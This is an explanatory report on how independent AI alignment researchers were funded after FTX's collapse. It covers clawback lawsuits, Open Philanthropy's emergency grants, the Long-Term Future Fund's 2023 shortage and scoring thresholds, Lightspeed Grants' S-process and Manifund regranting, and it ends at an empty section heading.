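In 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) includes a short passage on donations. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal staff, quotes it in full. According to the passage, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations. They pursued the largest first, then the next largest, then some of the smaller ones. They had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They had concluded that the likely recovery from the smallest donations wasn't worth the cost.

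It was hard to know what counted as "smallest", so a researcher with a $30,000 stipend could not rely on this. The Open Philanthropy post reports that many people and groups with grants under $50,000 had received clawback letters. Letters cost very little to send, so the estate had little reason to leave anyone out, even people it would never sue.

If the estate had a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit over a $20,000 grant, its claim would be worth $10,000 on average before costs, and lawyers' fees in a contested case could easily exceed that. With the same odds, a claim over a $500,000 grant would be worth $250,000. The researcher had to do a similar calculation. A bankruptcy lawyer might cost a large part of a $20,000 stipend, so it could be sensible to pay a fraction of the claim to end the matter.

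The lawsuits that followed mostly fit this reasoning. In May 2024 the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). As the two-year deadline approached, the estate filed more than thirty cases within a few days, including several against nonprofits and political committees, according to Molly White's cryptocurrency newsletter.

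Two of these cases, both filed on 8 November 2024, concerned small organisations that had received FTX money. In one, the estate sought $571,000 from Spartz Philanthropies, which operated as Nonlinear, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies* (2024). The other was against Goodly Labs, the nonprofit behind a project for labelling misinformation that had received a $500,000 regrant. The estate sued Goodly under fraudulent-transfer laws, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order on Motion to Dismiss*, and described its claim against Spartz as a fraudulent-transfer claim too. In both cases, the estate relied on the longer period for fraudulent transfers rather than the 90-day rule that many grantees had worried about most.

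No lawsuit against an individual researcher over a stipend has become public. The estate's deadline to sue has passed, apparently without the estate asking for an extension. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post from January 2025, explains that anyone the estate hadn't sued should now be safe, unless they had signed an agreement giving the estate more time to sue. Receiving a demand letter, or negotiating over one, didn't extend the deadline.

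Two recipients of small grants said in the comments under *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that they had kept the possibility of a claim in mind for more than two years. Neither described their research. One, in New Zealand, said the limit there was six years, so they couldn't yet be completely certain they were safe. They doubted that FTX's American lawyers would hire New Zealand ones over a fairly small grant, and described their attitude as "she'll be right". The other thought their grant had probably been too small for the estate to pursue.

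Some individuals may have settled privately, which would leave no court record. Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will >5% of an FTX grant be clawed back*, at one point put the chance at 73% that more than two individual workers would face a successful or continuing demand for over 5% of their grants by the end of 2026. This isn't strong evidence, because much of the discussion dates from early 2023 and traders disagreed about which settlements would count. One commenter, a lawyer, thought there were certainly more than two grantees for whom repaying only 6% would be a very good deal.

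Alignment researchers seem to have written little in public about losing or keeping FTX stipends, and they had good reason not to. In two posts, one on the examiner's report and one on the deadline for lawsuits, Open Philanthropy's legal staff told readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. A researcher who explained online how much money they had left, or how worried they were, could have weakened their position in a negotiation.

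People with direct FTX grants had no larger organisation to negotiate for them, but many others had received FTX money through a charity, and some of these charities' settlements protected them too. GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health, had passed on $1.5 million that came from FTX through another nonprofit. The estate proposed that the two organisations each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in return the estate could not pursue the charities that had received the money. Effective Ventures (EV), the pair of charities that housed EA Funds, reached its own agreement with the estate, which EV expected to settle the matter permanently for its projects.

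### Emergency funding

Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if their promised money hadn't arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and applicants could attach the proposal they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy told them not to write anything new.

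Applicants still had to meet Open Philanthropy's usual standards, which it expected to raise now that there was less money in the field. It warned that it might reject a sizeable share of them, though it would consider the benefits of stability for people whose plans had been suddenly disrupted. The staff put urgent cases first if they looked likely to succeed, and otherwise aimed to reply within six weeks. They did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. A guarantee could have made things worse, because an estate that knows a rich foundation will pay is more likely to sue a researcher and less likely to accept a small settlement.

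Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of individuals affected by the collapse, a total it updated in March 2024. This excludes emergency grants to organisations and, apparently, grants to individuals for other purposes. It would be enough for about 19 people at $40,000 each. The Future Fund had already made more than 30 grants for training and career changes by June 2022, so the programme could have replaced a meaningful part of what individuals lost. Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't say how many applicants were rejected, which would show how well the programme worked.

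Career transition money suited a student who had planned a summer of alignment research and now needed another way into the field. An established independent researcher who had just lost the next year's funding needed a grant for the research itself. They could apply for a general grant through the same form, but general grants had a higher bar, and the LTFF was raising its bar at the same time.

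Other help was mostly legal. Open Philanthropy's lawyers wrote explanations of bankruptcy law for grantees, followed the court documents and tried to organise further legal support. This helped people who couldn't afford a lawyer, although the lawyers represented only Open Philanthropy and couldn't advise anyone individually.

### Whether to give the money back

Reuters found that some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups, returned everything it had received from FTX. A reader of its announcement called this a good decision both ethically and strategically.

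The moral case for returning the grants is that the money may have been stolen from FTX's customers. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had stolen billions of dollars of their deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. If a grant came from someone's stolen savings, that person seems to have a better claim to it than a researcher, however useful the research. Many people would return a bicycle they had been given as a present if they learned it was stolen.

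This is harder to apply to someone who has already spent the money. A researcher who had lived on a stipend for six months had accepted it honestly, done the work and perhaps given up a salary to do it. They could repay it only from other savings or by borrowing. The money would also go to the estate rather than straight to a customer, and the estate's advisers had charged more than $19.6 million for their work in 2022 alone, according to a news report that a commenter quoted under *Will >5% of an FTX grant be clawed back*.

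Repaying early could be unwise even for someone who agreed with the moral argument. A settlement normally includes a promise that the estate won't ask for more, as GiveWell's did, but a grantee who sent the money back without one might get no such promise. It made sense for grantees to set unspent money aside and wait, if they could afford to. Few people living on a stipend could, so it mattered that Open Philanthropy would consider replacing money that a grantee had set aside.

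People also disagreed about how much recipients should have known. In comments on Beckstead and colleagues' resignation letter, former Alameda employees described arguments over risk-taking and poor control of money in the company's early days. Someone answering for Lightcone wrote that they had warned many people about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, though nobody they talked to had expected fraud on this scale. Lightcone had accepted his money anyway, partly because this left other funders more to spend elsewhere. These warnings circulated privately among well-connected people. A student with a $10,000 summer grant probably hadn't heard them, and it seems unfair to hold the student to the same standard as an organisation that had.

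In early 2024 the estate announced that it expected to repay customers in full, which led people to ask whether it still needed to pursue clawbacks, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. "In full" meant the value of customers' accounts in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were low, so many of them would still have been better off if FTX had never failed. But it was no longer obvious that a researcher's repaid stipend would go to someone who would otherwise lose out.

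One of the grantees who commented under *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gave away their entire grant after the deadline for lawsuits had passed. They divided it between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty.

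## The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money in 2023

After the FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was again the main funder accepting applications for small grants from anyone at any time of year. By August 2023 it was short of money. Its managers wanted to spend about $1 million a month on grants and expected to have roughly a third of that, even with Open Philanthropy's help. They raised the score an application needed to get funding, put some good applications on hold, and asked the public for donations.

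### How the threshold rose

A principal investigator and any interested colleagues scored each application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) from −5 to +5, and the LTFF funded it if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. In August 2023 it was 2.9, according to the LTFF's post for donors that month.

If three managers gave an application 3, 3 and 2, its average of 2.67 would have passed in July but not in August. Scores of 5, 2 and 2 would have passed at any of these thresholds. One very enthusiastic manager therefore helped an application, as the fund intended. It preferred to back a project that one manager loved and the others felt neutral about, according to the payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). One example is a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains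 websites for newcomers to the field. Two managers who had studied the application closely doubted that it met the bar, but the principal investigator strongly supported it and it passed the vote.

The scores were less precise than the decimals suggest. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would pass, so they scored less carefully when the answer seemed obvious. When the threshold rose from 2.5 to 2.9, it probably excluded some applications that had received only a rough score because they had looked safe.

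To show donors what each level of funding would buy, Caleb Parikh ranked six months of real applications by average score and added up their costs from the top. He and Linchuan Zhang picked some at random from each level, and Zhang blended them into fictional cases. These are some of the research stipends:

| Money for six months | Threshold | Stipend the fund could add at this level |
|---|---|---|
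| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | $55,000 for a year, for a computer science PhD studying how very capable models fail |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year, for a machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months, for a recent master's graduate working with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a year, for a computer science PhD moving into agent foundations |
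| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $40,000 for six months, for a junior engineer continuing alignment research |

The $85,000 application was for agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. It met the fund's bar only before November 2022. The $75,000 collaboration, on ways of testing whether AI systems are safe, met the bar of 2.5 but was at risk of going unfunded at 2.9, when the fund could afford only some of the projects at that level.

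Asking for less money didn't guarantee a better rank. The engineer asked for the smallest stipend in the table, but the application would have fallen short of every threshold the fund had used.

Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research. Some had a well-known mentor who was excited about the project, though the LTFF's managers were not. He thought the median such application would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. Such an applicant could have received a stipend in October 2022 but been rejected with the same proposal a few months later.

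### The August 2023 budget

Zhang and Parikh published the fund's budget on 29 August, as Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. The EAIF is the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for projects that support the effective altruism movement. The LTFF's part of the budget covered the next six months:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
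| Share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Expected donations from individuals | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Gap** | **$4.1 million** |

The gap equaled nearly 120 grants at the previous year's average of $34,600 each. The managers based the figure of $1 million a month on the stricter bar they had adopted in November 2022, not on the low bar of early that year.

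Open Philanthropy was adding $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The $0.7 million the fund expected from donors would bring in $1.4 million of this. Another $1.05 million would bring in the remaining $2.1 million, and donors would have to give the last $0.95 million or so unmatched. The fund therefore asked the public for about $2.7 million in total, including the $0.7 million it expected.

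An earlier estimate published on 2 August put the extra donations needed at only $1.27 million. That figure seems to be based on Open Philanthropy matching all of those donations. With the $3.5 million cap, raising that amount would still have left the fund about $500,000 short of its $6 million target for grants.

While they waited for donations, the fund's managers put on hold about the bottom 40% of applications that cleared the current bar. In a discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice in four months and heard nothing. They couldn't tell whether their application was on hold, under review or lost. The fund replied and apologised for missing the emails.

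One potential donor wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day, enough for around ten average grants, if they hadn't worried that AI safety money was helping to make AI more powerful. Several managers replied, but Zhang and colleagues later acknowledged that they couldn't give strong assurances that the fund's work did no harm.

### Why Open Philanthropy switched to matching

By Linch and calebp's count, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022. It had also been paying all of EA Funds' running costs. On 2 August 2023, calebp (2023) announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that the 2:1 match would replace Open Philanthropy's fixed grant for the next six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund got the same offer.

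The two organisations had become closely connected. Asya Bergal had chaired the LTFF since February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy that April. Claire Zabel, her supervisor there, was also on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds, and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Some LTFF managers thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views when choosing grants, but neither Parikh nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought this was necessary.

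After the FTX Future Fund closed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted the LTFF to be more clearly independent. Parikh hoped his managers would feel freer to support work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising, and that small projects would depend less on one funder. Applicants might also be more willing to criticise Open Philanthropy if a rejection there didn't affect their chances at the LTFF. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk to its own reputation from EA Funds' actions. Bergal planned to step down as chair in October, and Parikh would report to a different board member.

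Zabel explained that the match was meant to give more weight to the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the fund and chosen to support it. It excluded anyone giving the two funds more than $5 million a year, because matching them could make the funds dependent on another large donor. Under the old arrangement, smaller donors had a reason not to give, because an extra $1 from them could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less.

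The match was worth less to donors than its face value, because Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the same money on other work to reduce long-term risks. Suppose a donor thinks $1 spent by Open Philanthropy does v times as much good as $1 spent by the LTFF. Giving the LTFF $1 then does as much good as an unmatched gift of 1 + 2(1 − v) dollars. In Zhang's two examples, the $1 donation is worth $1.20 if v is 0.9 and $2.80 if v is 0.1.

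A commenter wondered whether the match was a polite way for Open Philanthropy to end its support. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar so far that about half of its earlier grants in this area would no longer have qualified, and it had sometimes ended support for other causes with one last large grant. Zabel warned readers not to treat the match as a strong endorsement. But she also said that the funds had supported many projects that seemed valuable and that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across, which is a reason to want the funds to survive without its support.

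### What caused the shortage

Linch and calebp thought donations had fallen mainly because of the FTX collapse, which left other organisations asking the same people for money, and partly because technology stocks and cryptocurrency had done badly. Both explanations are plausible, but in the September question session Linch and colleagues said they didn't know who some of their donors were, so they couldn't have known how much those people had lost on shares.

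The managers had also made little effort to raise money. Parikh estimated that the team spent about 100 times as long assessing and comparing applications as it did fundraising. Until shortly before the appeal, it hadn't offered to talk to its largest donors.

In 2022 the fund took in $7.4 million and made roughly $10 million in grants. If 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy, other donors gave about $370,000 a month. By the summer of 2023, Parikh expected $120,000 a month from individuals. The 2022 figure may include irregular gifts from large donors, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that these donations had fallen by about $250,000 a month.

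The amount the managers wanted to spend had grown by a similar sum, from roughly $760,000 a month to $1 million, even though they had raised their standards. Strong applications from MATS alumni were part of the reason. One manager said applications had increased about fivefold in one or two years. Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* reports a slower rise of about fourfold, from 211 applications in 2020 to 878 between March 2022 and March 2023.

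Open Philanthropy's change explains much less of the gap. Its 40% share in 2022 was worth nearly $250,000 a month, and the match on the expected $120,000 of donations would bring in $240,000. The important difference was that its contribution would now fall by $2 for every $1 that other donors cut. Under the old arrangement, Open Philanthropy could have responded to a fall in donations with a larger grant.

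Open Philanthropy could also have funded the rejected applicants directly, but it had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and didn't want to commit to evaluating every good application the LTFF couldn't afford. Habryka expected that most of these applicants would wait many months for an answer from Open Philanthropy or be sent back to the LTFF.

### Why the fund hadn't saved

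The LTFF spread its money over months but not years. If it raised an unusually large amount in August, it might keep some for September and October. In an unusually good year, it would look for more applications and lower its threshold for funding, and in a bad year it would raise the threshold or refer people to other funders. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tries to make the best grants it can over decades.

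The Long-Term Future Fund gave three reasons for this policy. Its managers weren't experts on when money for reducing long-term risks would do the most good, and thought donors should decide. Donors and large foundations could invest unspent money more aggressively than a charity could. And donors had complained when EA Funds was slow to distribute their money.

These arguments are reasonable from a donor's point of view, but not holding reserves meant that applicants had to absorb the changes in the fund's income. The managers said they were open to changing this policy.

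The fund had no savings, so money that arrived in August was worth much more to it than money that arrived later. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months. Most of the difference at six months came from the match, which turned $100 given in August into $300 but would have ended by then.

Tyler Maule, who commented on the appeal, thought that if these figures were right, the fund should borrow against the donations it expected at the end of the year. Zhang answered that the fund could borrow against firm promises but couldn't plan around money that people might give. Maule also suggested paying half of each stipend immediately and deciding on the rest three months later. Daniel Eth, another manager, thought that delaying payments would create many problems. A researcher who had asked for six months' living costs would have found it hard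 to plan, and might have spent much of the first three months looking for a job in case the rest didn't come.

The fund could also have offered everyone less money. A community organiser told Parikh that he would much rather get 30% of his budget than be rejected. Parikh was willing to adjust budgets, but he worried that grantees would feel unable to say no to a funder and would accept deals they'd rather refuse.

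### Was the whole field short of money?

In July 2023 John Wentworth, whose income then came from an LTFF grant, published *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For several years, grantmakers had told him they had enough money but not enough good people and projects to spend it on. Wentworth thought this had reversed within the previous month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the LTFF couldn't afford everything it wanted to support.

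He concluded that paying newcomers to learn the subject now made less sense for grantmakers, who already had more good researchers than they could afford. He thought applicants might improve their chances by asking for less, although grantmakers had always told him that most people asked for too little. He also thought people who could earn a lot might do more good by taking an ordinary job and donating. Porby, who did part-time safety work, was leaning towards this in a comment on Parikh's August update. Porby planned to keep their research hours low while pursuing a large income, and found it alarming that their earnings might one day exceed the fund's budget.

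Several people agreed with Wentworth that money was short, including someone at the LTFF and someone at FAR, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. But another commenter had asked Open Philanthropy staff, who said their main problem was a lack of qualified grantmakers. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy had money but couldn't hand it out quickly enough.

A commenter in the same discussion gave figures for 2022 that support this view. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth over $70 million, an average of about $1.3 million each, while the LTFF made 135 worth around $5 million, an average of about $38,000. If a small grant takes nearly as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff has a strong reason to support established organisations. The commenter thought it might be easier for an established organisation to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for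 an individual to get $10,000 from the LTFF.

Someone objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its own bar after FTX collapsed and had said this was because there was less money overall. A funder short only of staff would have had less reason to do that. Money and staff were probably both short. But Wentworth's claim fits small grants to individuals better than the whole field, because the main funder for individuals had little money while the richest funder had no open applications for alignment research. Linch believed that the weakest grants the LTFF was still making in September were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's weakest. If so, the LTFF was rejecting some projects that were better than some Open Philanthropy was funding.

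The LTFF was also short of staff. Habryka estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He described the next $1.3 million in donations as among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he wasn't sure the fund could make good use of more than about $2 million.

The managers' lack of time may also have made things harder for unknown applicants. Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, commented on Bergal's *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* that busy managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on others' impressions of applicants. As a result, the fund was much less likely to notice promising people from outside effective altruism and its neighbouring communities.

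### Recovery, and grants up to March 2024

By 13 September the fund had received about $1.1 million in donations and very reliable promises, or $3.3 million with the match, according to an update from Linch (2023). He no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. But over that period, $3.3 million would pay for about $550,000 of grants a month, a little over half of the target. He expected this to cover all the projects at the $1 million level in the table of fictional stipends and around half of those at the $5 million level. Someone like the master's graduate who wanted $75,000 would have had roughly an even chance of a grant.

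Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December, so the LTFF had raised at least $1.75 million from them and $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, or $5.25 million in less than five months. This was more than the $2.1 million it had expected without an appeal, but less than the $6.2 million it wanted.

Zhang and colleagues reported what the fund paid between May 2023 and March 2024. That period includes a few months before the appeal and a few after the match ran out, so the averages don't show how bad the worst months were.

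| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund went from about 20 grants a month to 13, but their average size hardly changed. It seems to have dealt with the shortage mainly by rejecting more applicants rather than by making smaller grants. If it had kept accepting 37.4% of applications, it would have approved about 309 of the 825 it decided on, instead of 159. A change in the mix of applicants may explain some of the difference. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of one batch of AI safety applications he looked at in 2023.

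The managers had recommended $6.29 million, about $930,000 more than the fund had paid by the end of March. Even the recommended amount averages $572,000 a month, below the $1 million a month they had hoped to spend.

Alignment researchers may have suffered less than other applicants. Around September 2023 the managers decided, apparently without objection, to spend nearly all of their limited money on alignment. They didn't keep to this for the whole period, since the payout report includes a $17,000 grant for research on biotechnology security. They also became somewhat stricter about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because other organisations had started funding and hiring more people for it.

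The grants Zhang and colleagues chose to describe include $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent computing power for his first technical safety project. He and his co-authors later published a test showing that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically follow them on hard ones. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, got $121,575 for a year, including a $71,000 stipend. The managers thought he could have earned much more elsewhere.

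The threshold peaked around September 2023 and by spring 2024 had fallen back to about its early 2023 level of 2.5. Zhang told donors that projects the fund had narrowly rejected the previous autumn would now narrowly pass. But the managers had advised rejected applicants to reapply if their applications became substantially more competitive, so applicants whose proposals hadn't changed would have had little reason to try again.

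## Lightspeed Grants and Manifund regranting from 2023

Oliver Habryka started Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, as the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was running short of money. He had spent more than five years making grants at the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and he thought funders served applicants poorly. Forms were needlessly complicated, donors often waited to see whether someone else would fund a project first, and answers could take months, which could be longer than a researcher needed to try out a small idea.

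Lightspeed had a budget of $5 million, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. Individuals, charities and projects without a charity behind them could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka expected the application form to take one to two hours, and his team held a weekly call where people who tended to put it off could fill it in together. Applications closed on 6 July, and most applicants would hear back within 30 to 60 days. Anyone who needed money sooner could opt in to "venture grants" and get a response within 14 days. For these, Lightspeed borrowed people from an SFF programme who already had budgets to spend at their own discretion.

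More than 200 applicants chose to be considered for both a venture grant and the full round. On 29 July the team told them that the venture grant period had ended, that they would probably get a decision around 14 August, and that money would go out by the end of August. That was within the 60 days, but too late for anyone who needed the money in July. It is unclear how many people got an answer within 14 days. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months because Lightspeed's email had bounced.

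### How the S-process divides the money

Lightspeed and SFF both used the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators estimate the value of giving each project different amounts of funding, and donors decide how much money each evaluator directs. An algorithm then combines their choices so that two evaluators who like the same project don't pay for it twice.

Suppose two donors, Maria and Tom, have $60,000 and $40,000 to give, and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, decide where the money goes. Maria lets Ana direct $40,000 and Ben $20,000. Tom lets Ana direct $10,000 and Ben $30,000. Ana and Ben therefore direct $50,000 each.

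Ana would first give an interpretability researcher $40,000, then up to $40,000 to someone working on agent foundations. Ben would give the interpretability researcher only $20,000, then up to $40,000 to a workshop. The algorithm first spends each evaluator's budget as if the other evaluator didn't exist.

| Project | Ana alone | Ben alone | Final grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
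| Agent foundations | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Workshop | $0 | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Adding up Ana's and Ben's choices would give the interpretability researcher $60,000, more than either of them wanted. Both offered to fund the same first $20,000, so they split that cost and each get $10,000 back. Ana puts her refund into agent foundations and Ben puts his into the workshop. This creates no new overlap, so the process stops. With more evaluators, it repeats until the refunds are close to zero.

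If Tom had let Ana direct $20,000 instead of $10,000, the agent foundations grant would have risen to $30,000 and the workshop grant would have fallen to $30,000, even though no one had changed their mind about either project. An applicant's grant can therefore depend on which evaluators the donors trust that year. Donors could also change how much they gave after seeing the evaluations, or withdraw.

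The S-process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the example, agent foundations got $20,000 even though Ben gave it nothing. At the LTFF, scores of 4 from Ana and 0 from Ben would have averaged 2, below the bar of 2.5. A researcher with an unusual idea probably had a better chance with the S-process than at the LTFF, provided one evaluator liked it.

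### What Lightspeed paid

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its original budget. SFF published the awards alongside its own for the second half of 2023, with each Lightspeed award split into two tranches. The first tranche totals about $5.7 million, close to the advertised $5 million, and the second about $4 million.

Of the 95 awards, 51 carry a person's surname, and these total about $3.9 million. Many were for other kinds of work, such as a podcast, a study of vegan nutrition or a campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. From their short titles, 23 appear to be for alignment research or training for it:

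| Lightspeed awards | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | $9.62 million |
| With a person's surname | 51 | $3.9 million |
| With a surname, for alignment research or training | 23 | $1.95 million |

The median of the 23 awards was $60,000, compared with $40,000 for the LTFF stipends of 2022, but Lightspeed didn't necessarily pay better, since a $60,000 award might cover six months or a year. SFF didn't give the lengths of the awards. It left the purpose of most of them for Lightspeed to announce later, and Lightspeed treated publishing its own list as a low priority once SFF's table was out. Awards listed under a surname also weren't necessarily for one person. "Campos Safer AI Project", at $325,800, was probably for an organisation, and some of the research awards above $200,000 may have paid for several people.

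Some of the $9.62 million was not new money either. SFF had already given the MATS training programme $885,000, which covered most or all of the $297,818 that Lightspeed recommended. The LTFF also received $197,659 from Lightspeed, and another $564,000 was recommended for it through SFF, so some of the money could reach individuals later.

Lightspeed seems to have held only one round. Habryka said at the launch that there would probably be more, but traders on a prediction market later put the chance of another before the end of 2024 at 30%. No results from a second round have appeared, and Manifund's 2026 bulletin does not list Lightspeed among active funders. It does list Lightcone Commons, a new programme that Habryka announced in 2026 and that divides money in a similar way. Someone who got a year's stipend from Lightspeed in August 2023 therefore had to look elsewhere for the next one.

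### How a regrant works

Manifund began its regranting programme in the summer of 2023, after meeting an anonymous donor who liked how the FTX Future Fund had let individuals make grants. The donor provided $1.5 million. Manifund planned to allocate about $2 million over six months through 14 regrantors, each with $50,000 to $400,000.

A regrant starts with a proposal on Manifund's public website. Often a regrantor already knows the researcher and asks them to post one. The regrantor commits part of their budget and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal and fits the organisation's charitable purposes. They can veto any grant but expect to defer to the regrantor in most cases. If they approve it, the money goes into the researcher's Manifund account, and the researcher withdraws it.

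Manifund helps individual researchers partly by handling administration. Many American donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that can usually pay only registered charities. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that a researcher who wanted this money would otherwise have to find a charity willing to receive it for them. Manifund is a charity, so it can take the donation, sign an agreement with the researcher and pay them.

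Anyone can see who received a Manifund regrant, how much they got and why. This can help a newcomer, because other funders can read a respected researcher's reasons for backing them. But it is a drawback for people who don't want to be named, as some EA Funds applicants don't. Manifund told people with sensitive proposals to try other funders, including the LTFF.

### The regrantors and their yearly budgets

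Most regrantors have other jobs. The first ten for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Manifund (2025) looked for people with good judgement who could spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could already direct money elsewhere.

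Regrantors have expertise that a small fund's staff may lack, but they don't always have time to use it. The five regrantors with the largest budgets in 2023 made fewer grants than Manifund had hoped. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was an exception and made nine grants to technical AI safety projects. Much of the five regrantors' money was still unspent in the last weeks of the year, when Hubinger and two others suddenly recommended more than Manifund had budgeted for. Manifund had to reject two grants it would normally have approved, and apologised to the applicants, who may have thought the money was theirs.

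The programme's money also comes a year at a time:

| Year | Money for regrantors |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.8 million |
| 2024 | Probably $1.4 million to $1.6 million |
| 2025 | $2.1 million |
| 2026 | At least $2 million sought, with a target of $5 million |

The 2023 figure combines $1.4 million for the five large regrantors with $400,000 for eleven smaller ones. The 2024 figure is less certain because the *Funding Program* entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects data about the field, gives a total of $1.4 million but also notes that the individual budgets add up to about $1.575 million. For 2025, Manifund had raised $2.25 million when it announced the regrantors. It asks large donors for 5% towards its own costs, which may explain why the budget it later published was slightly smaller.

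In mid-2026, Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, showed about $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023. Regrantors had spent $2.0 million of the 2025 budget by then. That leaves about $3.1 million for 2023 and 2024 together, which roughly matches the table.

Manifund needed new donations to fund regranting the next year. In 2023 the anonymous donor was open to renewing the programme but made no firm promise. Manifund hoped that good grants would encourage the public to add to regrantors' budgets, but most public donors preferred to choose projects themselves, and Manifund called fundraising its main constraint. For 2026, Manifund (2026) said that $2 million would pay for 10 to 15 regrantors with about $100,000 each, while $5 million would pay for 15 with $200,000 each and another 20 with $50,000 each. It also published *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), a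 list of people it hoped to give $50,000 each if it raised the $2 million, some of whom hadn't yet agreed. A researcher whose grant ended that summer couldn't know how many regrantors there would be or who they would be.

Manifund invited people to become regrantors with their own money if they had at least $50,000 to donate. It was particularly interested in employees of AI companies, many of whom could now afford it. Self-funded regrantors would make the programme less dependent on one large donor, but they can stop whenever they like.

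### How much a regrant pays

Manifund describes the typical regrant as $5,000 to $50,000. In the 2025 budget, 86 of the 146 grants, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, fell in this range. Another 54 were smaller, including conference travel grants of several hundred dollars each, and six were larger. The median was between $6,000 and $7,000.

This is far below the LTFF's median stipend of $40,000, and a researcher would need about six median regrants to match it. Some projects got money from several regrantors, but much of it went to organisations. The six best-funded projects, none of which was a single researcher's stipend, received nearly half of the money spent from the 2025 budget. They included $365,000 for Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very capable AI, and $100,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI.

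A few grants do seem to have covered living costs. Becker gave someone $32,000 to spend three months moving into AI safety research and software engineering, and Hobbhahn gave $20,000 in two payments for three months of full-time work on Inspect, software for testing AI models. If the $20,000 was all pay, it came to about $6,700 a month, almost exactly the LTFF's median rate in 2022. But it lasted half as long as a typical LTFF stipend, so the recipient would need more money sooner.

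### Timaeus and Rob Long

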